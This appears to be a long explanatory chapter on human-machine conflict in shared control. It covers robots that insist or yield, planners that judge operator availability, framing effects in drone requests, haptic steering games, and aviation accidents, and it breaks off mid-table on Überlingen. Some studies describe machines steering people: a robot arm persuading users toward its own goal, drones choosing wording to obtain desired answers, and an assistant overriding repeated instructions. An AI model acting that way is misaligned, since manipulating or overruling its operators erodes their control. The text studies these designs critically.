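Some researchers have built robots that weigh insisting against yielding in this way. The *bounded-memory adaptation model* represents the person mainly by one trait, *adaptability*. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot moving a table, which they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. If they start in opposite directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. Adaptability is the probability of that switch, from 0 for someone who always insists to 1 for someone who almost surely switches. The model assumes that people react only to the last few steps (the "bounded memory"), which keeps the calculation manageable.

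When two partners carrying a table push it with equal force in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so their conflict stalls the task. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The joystick only sends requests, and the arm can complete the task without them, so a planner rewarded only for completing the task would ignore the user. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted 0.32 from the robot's reward for every step in which it seemed to be pursuing a different goal from the user's.

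The task was to pick up one of two bottles, and the robot's reward was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other. If we ignore the slight discount on later rewards, three steps of open disagreement reduce the robot's reward by 0.96, just under the one point it can gain by getting the better bottle. Four steps reduce it by 1.28, so the robot would do better to accept the other bottle than to disagree for that long.

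To switch goals, the user also has to realise what the robot is aiming for. A movement straight ahead could lead to either bottle, while a movement to the right clearly leads to the right-hand one. In the model, the chance that the user switches is their adaptability multiplied by the probability they assign to the robot having the other goal. If their adaptability is 0.75, a movement that leaves them undecided has a 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% chance of changing their goal, and one that makes them 90% sure has a 67.5% chance. The clearer movement also incurs more of the penalty, because disagreement is penalised only to the extent that the user can perceive it.

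In the experiment, 51 people first said which bottle they wanted the arm to take. The researchers then made the other bottle the better one. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots.

| What the robot did | Participants | How many went for the robot's bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Always moved towards its own bottle | 18 | All |
| Estimated the user's goal and adaptability, and insisted or yielded | 16 | 12 at least once, 9 in the last trial |
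| Helped users towards their own goal | 17 | 2 at some point |

Only one of the people who changed their preference gave a reason that had nothing to do with the robot, so the robot's insistence changed people's minds. Users of the second robot gave it an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, which was higher than the rating users of the first robot gave theirs. It was not significantly lower than the rating from people whose robot always obeyed.

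The result on trust is weaker than it looks. With 16 or 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. The researchers also told users of the second and third robots that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They report no such warning to users of the first robot, which disobeyed most, so some of the distrust may have come from surprise.

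The better bottle was also better only in the robot's calculations, where the researchers gave it a higher reward to imitate a case where, for example, one bottle is heavier. Participants lost nothing of consequence by switching, and people who have reasons for their choice would probably be harder to persuade. Even here, three of the 12 who had gone along with the robot went back to their own bottle in the last trial, so a person who gives way once may not do so again.

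A robot can also learn what a person wants too late to act on it. In simulations, the robot sometimes took its own bottle even though the simulated user was completely stubborn. These users had begun by moving straight ahead, which didn't show which bottle they wanted. By the time they steered towards their own bottle, the arm was so close to the other one that it carried on.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that mutual adaptation also improved performance, with comparable trust, when people and robots handled objects together and in social navigation, where robots move among people. A later review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025), describes work on mutual adaptation in manufacturing, assistive technology and brain-computer interfaces, and still cites the bounded-memory model as a guide.

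### Is the operator free to help?

A hidden trait can also be a passing state, such as being too busy to answer. Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming*, review planners that estimate this state. The planners use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model for choosing a series of actions when some of the situation is hidden. After each step, the system does two things:

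1. It predicts how the hidden state may have changed as a result of its last action.
2. It compares what it observes with what each possible state would have produced, and adjusts the probabilities.

It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later steps as well as the next one.

In an experiment by Gateau and others, volunteers helped autonomous vehicles identify targets in a search and rescue mission while memorising series of digits. An eye tracker recorded where on the screen they looked. One version of the planner used this to judge whether the volunteer was available before requesting help, and the other did not. Volunteers did better on the memory task with the planner that used their gaze, and the vehicles' mission scores were about the same with both.

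The planner achieved this by leaving busy operators alone and having the vehicles identify targets themselves, at a greater risk of error. The designers made up the figures for how accurately people and vehicles recognise targets, and took people's response times from another study. The mission score also did not include the memory task, so the planner protected it only as a side effect. With different accuracy figures, the planner might have interrupted people more often.

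A second planner was designed for the ground robot whose operators missed the low-battery warning. Its hidden state was whether the operator was attentive or tunnelling, and its possible actions included getting the operator's attention and launching a countermeasure. The planner allowed for its tunnelling detector's known error rates instead of assuming that every detection was correct.

This partly solves the problem of false alarms. With the detector in the earlier example, which raised 99 false alarms for every 9 correct ones, the probability of tunnelling after one alarm is about 8%. A second alarm raises it to 45% and a third to 88%, if the operator's state hasn't changed and the errors are independent. A planner can therefore begin with something harmless, such as a sound, and remove a display only after several alarms. But a detector that mistakes someone's ordinary concentration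 for tunnelling will probably do so again a minute later, so the second alarm should raise the probability by much less.

The operator's availability is one of several conditions that can matter. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib argue in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* that how well a shared-autonomy system works depends on how, when and under what conditions the operator intervenes.

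### Can the wording of a question change the answer?

The Toulouse researchers who developed these planners have also studied how operators respond to the machine's requests. According to Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and give losses more weight than equal gains. An operator may therefore respond differently to the same fact when it is presented as a loss, which is called a *framing effect*.

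de Souza, Chanel and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Operator’s Decisions Based on Prospect Theory*, had 20 graduate students answer questions from three simulated drones. Some were distributing eight first-aid kits to earthquake victims, and the others were collecting eight rocks on Mars. Everyone used the same interface, and only the story differed. When a drone found something, the operator had ten seconds to say yes or no, and silence counted as no. The drone might say that there was a 60% chance that the kit would be useful, or that there was a 40% chance that it would be wasted, which means the same.

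The researchers fitted curves to the answers. When a kit or container was as likely to be wasted as useful, the curves imply these shares of "yes" answers:

| Story | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 91% | 75% |
| Mars | 86% | 63% |

Souza, Chanel and colleagues (2016), in *Towards human-robot interaction*, found the same kind of effect with 14 people. The size of the effect is uncertain, because another regression in the 2020 paper implies that positive wording would raise a 50% chance of "yes" only to about 56%. The evidence for a difference between the two stories is weaker still, because a different group of people worked on each and the result was significant only at the 10% level.

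Participants also said yes more readily the more kits or containers they had already used. De Souza and colleagues explain that people at first felt they owned the kits and were reluctant to lose them. A simpler explanation is that each mission lasted about three minutes and leftover kits were useless, so it made sense to wait for a good opportunity early on and accept a poorer one later, even for someone who felt no attachment to the kits.

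From these results the researchers built a model that predicted about 82% of the answers correctly. In the earthquake story, it did better than always predicting "yes", which would have been right about 65% of the time. But it was barely more accurate than that rule in cases with a 40–60% chance of success, where the researchers expected wording to matter most. It predicted "yes" in nearly all of those cases and was right in 76% of them, the same share in which people said yes. In the Mars story, the model did better than always predicting "yes" even in the 40–60% range.

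A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't take the wording the operator saw as an input. It calculates one utility for the positive wording and one for the negative, and predicts "yes" if the first is higher. As printed, it gives the same prediction for both wordings, so, unlike the fitted curves, it can't show whether rewording a question would change the answer.

De Souza and colleagues wanted a system that would choose the wording most likely to produce the decision the mission guidelines require. One can treat this as a two-move game in which the drone chooses the wording and the operator then answers. The drone's best move is easy to find by working backwards from the operator's likely answers. If the guidelines call for releasing a kit with a 50% chance of being useful, the drone should use the positive wording, because 91% of operators would then agree instead of 75%.

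That solution works only as long as operators don't know about it. In the experiment, the drones chose the wording at random, so it carried no information. If a drone said "useful" only when a yes would suit its plan, experienced operators would learn to treat the word as a recommendation. Some would follow it without looking at the number, and others would resent the attempt to steer them. Either way, the curves from the experiment would no longer predict their answers. The researchers left a test of deliberately chosen wording for later. A drone could also state both probabilities, a 60% chance of use and a 40% chance of waste, which would probably reduce the framing effect but give up the influence the researchers wanted.

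### When the person knows less than the machine

A person's next action depends on what they believe, and that belief may be out of date. A planner can account for this by keeping two descriptions of the situation, one of the facts as far as the machine can tell and one of what the person probably believes. It uses the person's probable beliefs to predict their actions, and its own description of the facts to predict the consequences.

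Ressac, the helicopter that went on to waypoint beta when everyone expected it to continue to alpha, had no such second description. Suppose its software had estimated a 90% probability that the crew did not know phase 1 was over, and had assigned the resulting confusion a penalty of 10 (the numbers are invented). Continuing in silence would have an expected penalty of 9. If sending a message carried a penalty of 1 and the crew took it in 80% of the time, the total would be 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Waiting for the crew to confirm might carry a penalty of 2 and remove the confusion altogether, which would make it the best option. If the helicopter were short of fuel and the penalty for waiting rose to 5, the message would be better. The software could thus choose between the two remedies that Pizziol and colleagues proposed for hidden transitions, informing the other party and requiring a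 shared decision.

To estimate what people believe, however, a machine needs information about what they have noticed, and the experiment with the ground robot showed that an eye tracker provides only part of it.

People also have expectations about what the machine will do, and planning researchers call a plan *explicable* if it fits them. Suppose a warehouse robot can save two minutes by setting off in what looks like the wrong direction. If there is a 40% chance that a worker will stop it, and each stop delays it by six minutes, the average delay is 2.4 minutes. This is more than the robot would save, so it should take the longer route that everyone expects. If a half-minute explanation would reduce the chance of a stop to 10%, the explanation and the remaining stops would take 1.1 minutes on average, so the unusual route would be worth taking.

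A useful explanation gives the worker only the missing fact that makes the robot's route sensible, such as that a door on the usual route is locked, rather than the robot's whole map. To find that fact, the planner can add missing facts to its model of the worker one at a time until the best plan in that model matches its own. This works when the worker and the robot differ in what they know. If the worker knows about the door and still wants the robot to wait there, no missing fact will settle the matter. An explanation may then only reveal the disagreement, as it seems to have done in the MAHALO trials.

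### A household robot and the person at the sink

In a home, a robot also meets people who aren't working with it. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a robot that has to put an apple in a sink where somebody is washing their hands. The robot could wait, use another sink, ask its user for instructions or talk to the person. The best choice depends on whether the user is in a hurry or cares more about politeness.

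The user first chooses a solution for each of 20 example scenarios and marks how urgent each scenario is. When a conflict later arises, the system identifies what kind it is. The object that the robot needs may be missing or in the wrong state, a person may be in the way, or someone else may be trying to talk to the robot. A language model then summarises the user's choices for conflicts of the same kind and predicts what the user would want now.

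In tests, the most accurate version classified 95% of normal situations correctly but only 77% of conflicts. These figures measure how well it detects conflicts, not how well it predicts users' preferences. Li and colleagues built an interface that lets users rate the predicted solutions, but they treat the ratings as feedback for future studies. Five examples of each kind of conflict are not many, given that 36 solutions per controller were too few for MAHALO's neural networks, though this system only has to choose among four options.

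The robot checks for conflicts only within about a metre, because people further away may have moved by the time it arrives. This avoids many false alarms, but the robot then reacts to people instead of planning around them. If it could predict that someone washing their hands would finish in 20 seconds, it might avoid the conflict by driving more slowly.

### How a wrong human model creates conflicts

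All these planners depend on their predictions of people, and an error in the human model can cause the conflict that the model was meant to prevent. In the first example, the robot began with a 50% probability that its operator was stubborn, and one refusal was enough to make it yield. With the same values and a different starting point, a stubborn operator would have a different experience:

| Initial probability of "stubborn" | Refusals before the robot yields |
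|---|---|
| 0% | It never yields |
| 5% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the robot's initial probability is zero, no evidence can change its estimate, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A robot that starts at 5% learns eventually, but only by provoking four clashes. The robot in the last row avoids all clashes, but it never finds out that an operator is adaptable, because it never tries plan A and so gives the operator no chance to accept it.

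The bottle experiment provides some evidence on both errors. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that their first and third robots are special cases of the second. The robot that always went for its own bottle acts as if everyone's adaptability were 1. The robot that always helped the user acts as if adaptability were 0 and both bottles were equally good. Assuming full adaptability was wrong for many people, since 7 of the 16 users of the second robot kept to their own bottle in the last trial. People also had less trust in the robot that acted on this assumption. Assuming no adaptability was wrong for the 12 of those 16 users who went along with the robot at least once. It caused no visible conflict, but people kept choosing the bottle the researchers had defined as worse.

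Tests with simulated users can miss such errors. The researchers ran the second robot with simulated users 1,000 times at each level of adaptability before reporting how people used it. These simulated users switched goals according to the same rule that the robot used to predict them. Such a test can show that the planner works if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do.

A machine can learn a wrong model of people even if nobody programs one into it. Suppose two copies of a robot learn by trial and error to pass each other in a corridor. Both may end up always keeping left, and they will never collide in training. If the robot then works in a building where half of the people keep right, it will meet those people head-on, because its training partner always followed the same convention. Training with more varied partners would help, provided that they cover the ways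 people behave.

The list of hypotheses can be wrong as well as the probabilities. The robot with the bottles knows which one is better, because the researchers told it. It can explain a refusal only by the user's goal or stubbornness, never by a fault in its own plan. Suppose the robot in the first example also considers that something only the operator can see may be blocking plan A. It gives this a probability of 20% and splits the rest equally between "stubborn" and "adaptable". An operator who sees the obstacle will certainly refuse. After one refusal, the probability that the plan is blocked rises to about 29%. The robot then has a reason to look again or ask, which it would not have if it could only blame its partner's stubbornness.

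The same reasoning applies when the machine is the one that refuses. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a person who gives an instruction and an assistant that then obeys it or overrides it to prevent harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant sees a 30% chance that an instruction is harmful. Obeying is worth 5 if the instruction is safe and −20 if it is harmful, and refusing is worth 0. Obeying then has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5, which is less than 0, so the assistant refuses and says why.

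The person now repeats the instruction. If people do this 90% of the time when the action is safe, but only 20% of the time when it is harmful and someone has just warned them, the chance of harm falls to about 9%. Obeying is now worth about 2.8. An assistant that treats the repetition as mere stubbornness will keep refusing. If it instead assumes that people always listen to warnings, it will obey someone who hasn't heard the warning.

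## How are conflicts reduced when a person and a machine steer together?

In *haptic shared control*, a person and a machine both apply force to the same control, such as a steering wheel that a driver and a motor turn together. The wheel responds to the sum of their torques, so the driver can usually overrule the motor by pushing harder.

*A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in earlier studies, drivers with haptic guidance kept larger safety margins and made fewer steering movements than drivers without it. But the guided drivers also had to apply more torque, because the aid often steered differently from what they intended. Scholtens's master's thesis, *Reducing conflicts in Haptic Shared Control during curve negotiation* (2018), adds that some drivers complained of fighting the system. A driver who switches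 the aid off for this reason loses all its benefits.

### Measuring a conflict on the wheel

Scholtens and colleagues count a conflict whenever the driver and the aid apply torque in opposite directions. The average over a bend is the share of time spent in conflict. The thesis evaluates 178 metres around each bend, which took 7.4 seconds at the fixed speed of 24 metres a second (86 km/h), so a share of 0.5 would mean 3.7 seconds of opposing torques.

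This measure reflects how long a conflict lasts but not how strong it is. A driver who resists with 0.1 newton metres for four seconds gets a higher score than one who resists with 2 newton metres for one second. Scholtens did not compare the size of the opposing torques, because the aids in the experiment worked too differently for a fair comparison.

The measure also misses some disagreements about how much to steer. Suppose a driver thinks a bend needs 2 newton metres of torque. If the aid supplies 3, the driver pushes back with 1, which counts as a conflict. If the aid supplies only 1, the driver adds the missing 1, which doesn't count as a conflict even though the gap is just as large. A designer can therefore lower the score by weakening the guidance, or eliminate conflicts by having the aid supply no torque.

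### Why the first personal guidance failed

Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, suspected that the extra torque came from many small conflicts between individual drivers and an aid that steered the same way for everyone. Their aid looked a short distance ahead and steered to keep the car in its lane. When they adjusted its settings to each driver, its steering angles matched the drivers' better. But the torques hardly fell, because driver and aid still differed in their timing and position in the lane.

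Scholtens points out in a thesis that no setting allowed this aid to cut corners, as many drivers do. Adjusting it to a driver also changed how strongly it pushed. Van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2015) analysed this side effect in *Haptic Guidance, Interaction Between the Guidance Model and Tuning*.

If a steering aid responds to the error it predicts, doubling how far it looks ahead also roughly doubles its torque. For example, at 24 metres a second, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane will be 0.29 metres further to the side after 0.7 seconds, and 0.59 metres after 1.4 seconds. A driver might feel that the aid had become more forceful, though its designers only meant to change its timing.

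### Four design choices

To avoid such side effects, van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017), in *Four design choices for haptic shared control*, divided the design into four parts that engineers can adjust separately:

- The *reference path* is how the aid would drive the road by itself.
- The *amount of support* is how much of the steering torque for that path the aid supplies.
- The *strength of feedback* is how hard the aid pushes when the car leaves the path.
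- *Authority* here means how stiff the wheel becomes around the angle the aid prefers, and so how hard it is to overrule.

In the version that Scholtens and colleagues built, the aid's torque is

*T* = *S* × *δ* + *F* × (*a* × *y* + *b* × *ψ*)

Here *δ* is the steering angle the reference path requires, *y* is the car's distance from the path, and *ψ* is the difference in heading. *S* sets the amount of support, *F* sets the strength of feedback, and *a* and *b* determine how much each error counts.

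Suppose a bend requires 1.5 newton metres of steering torque and the aid supplies 60% of this as support. A driver who is exactly on the path gets 0.9 newton metres of help and supplies the other 0.6. The aid adds feedback only when the car leaves the path. Scholtens and colleagues compare feedback to a teacher who corrects every small mistake, and support to one who shows the way.

### Did the new design reduce conflicts?

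Sixteen people aged 23 to 28 tested the design in a driving simulator. On the first day they drove without help, and the researchers fitted a reference path to their average driving. On the second day they drove through five left-hand and five right-hand bends under several conditions, including with the new aid and with an older one that steered towards the centre of the lane using feedback only. The researchers kept authority at its normal level throughout, so they did not test the fourth design choice.

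Conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent with the new aid than with the old one. Drivers using the new aid applied 3.2 times less torque than with the old aid and 2.8 times less than without any aid. However, they did not rate the new aid as significantly more useful or satisfying than either alternative.

Torque fell partly because the motor was doing much of the steering. Drivers supplied only about 36% of the torque they used when driving without help. According to the thesis, this reduces the benefits of haptic shared control, such as keeping the driver involved.

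The new aid differed from the old one in its path, its support and its feedback settings, so it is hard to say which change helped most. Scholtens and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the support, because the feedback torques were similar with both aids. Adding support to the old aid without changing its path would test this explanation better.

One result seems to contradict the idea that human-like paths prevent conflict. Conflicts were more frequent in right-hand bends, where the reference path matched average driving to within about 4 centimetres, than in left-hand bends, where it matched to within about 17 centimetres. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the less accurate path in left-hand bends happened to lead towards the inside of the bend, where drivers wanted to go.

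The thesis offers another explanation, which fits how the measure works. Drivers tended to keep to the right of the lane. In left-hand bends, this meant steering more than the aid suggested, so they added torque in the same direction. In right-hand bends, they had to steer less, so they pushed against the aid, and the measure counted only this as a conflict.

### Average or personal path?

The thesis also reports a condition in which the new aid followed a path fitted to the individual driver instead of an average path. Conflicts, driver torque and lane position did not differ significantly between the two versions. Drivers rated the personal version as more useful and satisfying than both the old aid and driving without help, but they did not rate the average-path version above both. However, the ratings of the two new versions did not differ significantly, so this isn't good evidence that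 the personal path was better.

It was also a weak test, because the personal paths were not significantly closer than the average path to how the same people drove without help on the second day. The model that generated the paths always entered a bend from the centre of the lane, but many drivers did not. MAHALO's personal advisories for air traffic controllers had a similar problem.

Drivers' reactions varied. On a satisfaction scale from −2 to 2, one driver rated the personal version 2 and the average version 0.2, while another rated them 1.2 and 0.8. Some drivers preferred the average path even though the personal one fitted them well.

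Better models might still make personal paths worthwhile. In *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*, De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues studied remote operation of a device and modified the path that the aid supported. Scholtens cites this work as evidence that personal paths can reduce conflicts outside driving.

### Steering as a game

When two parties share a wheel, the best torque for each depends on what the other does. Mathematicians call such a situation a *game*. Suppose the driver's target is +1, one unit to the right, and the aid's is −1, one unit to the left. Each party pays the squared gap between the total steering and its own target, plus the square of its own effort. If the driver applies *d* and the aid applies *m*, the costs are

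driver: (*d* + *m* − 1)² + *d*²

aid: (*d* + *m* + 1)² + *m*²

A driver steering alone would apply a torque of 0.5, because the extra effort of steering further would outweigh the benefit. If the driver starts with 0.5, the aid's best response is −0.75. The driver's best response to that is 0.875, and the aid's next is about −0.94. The torques keep growing toward +1 for the driver and −1 for the aid.

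The car then goes straight, which neither party wanted, and each incurs a penalty of 1 for missing its target and 1 for its effort. If both had let go of the wheel, the car would also have gone straight, but each penalty would have been only 1. Neither party can do better by easing off alone, though. If the driver went back to 0.5, the car would turn left and the driver's penalty would rise from 2 to 2.5. Both parties are acting sensibly, and someone who saw only the car's path would not notice a conflict.

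Na and Cole describe four ways to model steering by a driver and a collision avoidance system. The table applies them to the one-step example:

| Model | Driver | Aid | Total | Driver's cost | Aid's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: each steers as if alone | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nash: both choose at once | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stackelberg: the aid leads, the driver responds | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 1.28 | 1.80 |
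| Cooperative: lowest total cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the Stackelberg model, the aid accounts for the driver's response before it acts. For every extra unit the aid pushes, the driver pushes back by half a unit, which cancels half of the extra effort. The aid therefore pushes less than in the Nash model, and both parties are better off. The driver gains more because the car now goes slightly to the right.

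The cooperative solution is better still, but it isn't stable because, if the aid stops steering, the driver can reduce their own cost from 1 to 0.5 by steering right. Designers can program the aid to hold back, but they can't ensure that the driver will do the same.

Anticipating the driver works only if the aid correctly identifies where the driver wants to go. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review, warns that the two may fail to cooperate if the aid misjudges the driver's intentions. Suppose the aid in the example assumes that the driver also wants to go left. It applies only −0.2, leaving the rest to the driver, but the driver applies +0.6 and the car goes 0.4 to the right.

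The example also shows that the driver and the aid don't need identical targets. If the aid's target were +0.5 instead of −1, it would apply no torque in the Nash solution, and with any target between +0.5 and +2 it would push in the same direction as the driver. This fits the conclusion of Scholtens and colleagues that an aid should support the direction the driver first wants to go, even if its path doesn't exactly match the driver's.

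Real steering is a *differential game*, in which the driver and the machine act continuously and each torque affects where the car goes next. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* examines the Nash and Stackelberg models as descriptions of how drivers respond when a car steers by itself. Na and Cole (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, tested a model based on the Nash solution. A reliable model would let engineers predict drivers' responses with fewer expensive field tests. However, drivers may need practice to find their best response, and an emergency may end before they find it.

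### Cruise control based on the driver's own limits

Drivers using adaptive cruise control have to know when to take over. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, proposed designing the system around the mental models that drivers already use. They divide speed control into three skills: keeping a steady speed, following another car, and braking to avoid a collision. In their proposal, the system handles the first two and leaves the third to the driver. The system would then reach its limit when the driver would normally start braking, a point that experienced drivers already recognise.

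Goodrich and Boer located this point using two cues. *Time headway* is the distance to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed, and *time to collision* is that distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose a car moves in 30 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 25 metres a second, giving a headway of 1.2 seconds. If the other car is travelling at 20 metres a second, the time to collision is 6 seconds. If it is also travelling at 25, the gap stays the same and the cars will not collide. The driver may brake for the slower car but not for the one matching their speed, although the headway is the same.

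In a simulator, cars cut in front of people using ordinary cruise control. A boundary based on these two cues correctly separated braking from not braking in over 85% of samples. On a test track with professional drivers, a similar boundary produced one false alarm and missed no braking. Both results somewhat overstate the boundaries' accuracy, because the researchers fitted each boundary to the same data they tested it on.

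They also tried two simple automatic systems on real cars. Professional drivers first matched the speed of the car in front and then settled at a comfortable distance. Test drivers disliked a system that braked hard when the gap was closing only slowly, and another that braked, coasted and braked again.

According to Goodrich and Boer, a more capable system isn't necessarily safer. They cite a simulator study of cruise control that could brake a little by itself. Most users waited for a warning before intervening, and some crashed. If a system does some of the emergency braking, drivers can no longer use their own sense of when to brake to judge when to intervene. This explanation is plausible, but Goodrich and Boer did not compare a finished system based on their principles with an ordinary one.

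### What happens when the driver or the aid is wrong?

An aid that never opposes the driver can't correct the driver's mistakes. In an experiment by Mulder and Abbink, described in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), haptic shared control reduced the hit rate from 21.2% to 15.2% when drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact. Guidance that copied those drivers' actions would presumably have prevented fewer hits.

Scholtens's thesis also contains a sign of this trade-off. Scholtens measured how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver stopped adjusting the steering. This margin averaged 5.81 seconds without help and 6.62 seconds with the old aid, which caused the most conflicts. That improvement was significant, but neither version of the new aid improved the margin significantly over driving without help.

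The steering game shows why the trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose the aid can give its own target no weight, the same weight as in the example, or four times as much. In each case both parties choose at once:

| Weight of the aid's target | Driver's torque | Aid's torque | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

If there is an obstacle on the right that the driver hasn't seen, the last row is the safest. If the obstacle is on the left and the aid has missed it, the last row is the most dangerous, even though the driver is pushing three times as hard as in the first row, because its setting makes the aid's mistake harder to correct.

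*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examines the second kind of error. In a driving simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a country road while the car controlled its own speed. In every automated trial, the aid followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The researchers had warned participants that the aid might make dangerous mistakes, but the aid gave no alarm when it made one.

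Each person drove four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, the aid stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and began to return only after the torque had stayed below that level for a second. The low threshold makes it easy to correct the aid, but also easy to switch off its protection by accident. At the experiment's speed of 50 km/h, the car travelled about 14 metres in that second.

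The more the torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions increased it. The link between conflict and feeling misunderstood is only a correlation, and an aid that steers towards a motorcyclist may well cause both. Low conflict would not have been a good result here if it meant that the driver had followed the aid into the motorcyclist. George and colleagues recommend making it effortless for drivers to intervene. They regard their results as preliminary because they tested a small group of similar people and kept both aids simple.

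Some conflict can also be useful for teaching, because a learner would gain little from guidance that always matched what they were already doing. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes using haptic shared control to teach advanced driving skills, with 48 participants in a racing simulator.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where a mistake has no physical consequences. In *Design and real-world evaluation of three types of haptic lane-keeping support systems*, Roozendaal compared three designs by testing them with truck drivers on real roads. Roozendaal noted that it was unclear how design choices affect steering and driver acceptance outside a simulator.

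Designers can soften the trade-off by making the aid strict only where it needs to be. Scholtens suggests giving the aid less authority close to its intended path, so that drivers can move freely around it. The aid could then become firmer near the edge of the lane. Scholtens also suggests limiting how far an aid adapts to its driver, because copying someone who cuts corners sharply could be unsafe, and drivers tend to take more risks when they have guidance.

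Scholtens and colleagues mention another option, which is to adjust the aid's authority according to how firmly the driver grips the wheel. However, a driver with a firm grip may be determined to steer without having seen the obstacle.

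## Who should have the final say when operator and automation disagree?

When a driver and a steering aid apply opposing torques, the wheel follows the stronger one. Most systems can't settle conflicts this way, because the operator and the automation use different controls or because one of them only gives advice. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which of them has the final say. There are four main answers, each with a good argument behind it.

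The first answer is that the human always decides. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes this as a principle of human-centred automation. The practical reason he gives is that computers can fail through faulty hardware, software errors or wrong data, so operators have to constantly watch any computer that can take control, on top of their other work. A person may also recognise a situation that no designer foresaw.

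A second answer is that the machine decides in defined emergencies. Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but it takes control and flies the recovery itself if the pilot doesn't respond. It doesn't wait for authorisation because a pilot who has lost consciousness can't give it. Inagaki quotes Rouse's (1988) more general argument that people who have enough attention left to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

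The third is that authority changes with the situation. Suppose an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off. Below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should stop, and above it the pilot should take off and return for an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and start braking. Inagaki calculated the expected loss from each decision, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. In his model, the pilot should have the final say well below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

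The fourth is to let a third person decide. An air traffic controller can see aircraft that a pilot can't, and doesn't have to struggle with the controls. A third person can also break a tie without having an earlier answer to defend, as in the experiments on tiebreakers. But in an emergency, this person may not have the time or the good information needed to decide.

### Nagoya: two pilots' worth of control

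The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) concerns China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in Japan on 26 April 1994. Only 7 of the 271 people on board survived, according to the American investigators of the NTSB (1994). The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* gives the sequence:

1. The copilot was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally activated the go-around mode, which makes an aircraft abandon its landing and climb.
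2. The thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The copilot pushed the control column forward to get back down.
3. The crew engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode. To compensate for the copilot's push, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, towards its nose-up limit.

Inagaki explains that the autopilot treated the copilot's push as a disturbance to cancel, while the copilot thought the aircraft was descending badly and needed a harder push. They were in much the same position as the driver and the aid in the steering game, where each party's best response to resistance is to apply more force.

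The crew had the final say in principle, since they could have disconnected the autopilot. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reports that they tried to overpower it instead, and that the investigators criticised the design of the flight controls as well as the crew and their training. Pushing hard is a natural way to override a machine, but here it did not disconnect the autopilot. Airbus had offered a modification in 1993 that would have made the autopilot disconnect under a strong enough push in go-around mode, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

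The accident is therefore a good argument for an override that works the way people instinctively use it, but a weaker one for always preferring the human's decision. Either the copilot or the autopilot could have flown the aircraft alone. If the copilot had stopped pushing early on, the autopilot would probably have climbed away safely, and the crew could have tried another approach.

### Überlingen: the controller or the collision-avoidance system?

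Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft and, if a collision threatens, advises the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on two converging aircraft coordinate their advisories, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for both. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings:

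| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | The system alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down as the system advises its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing pilot begins to follow the advisory |
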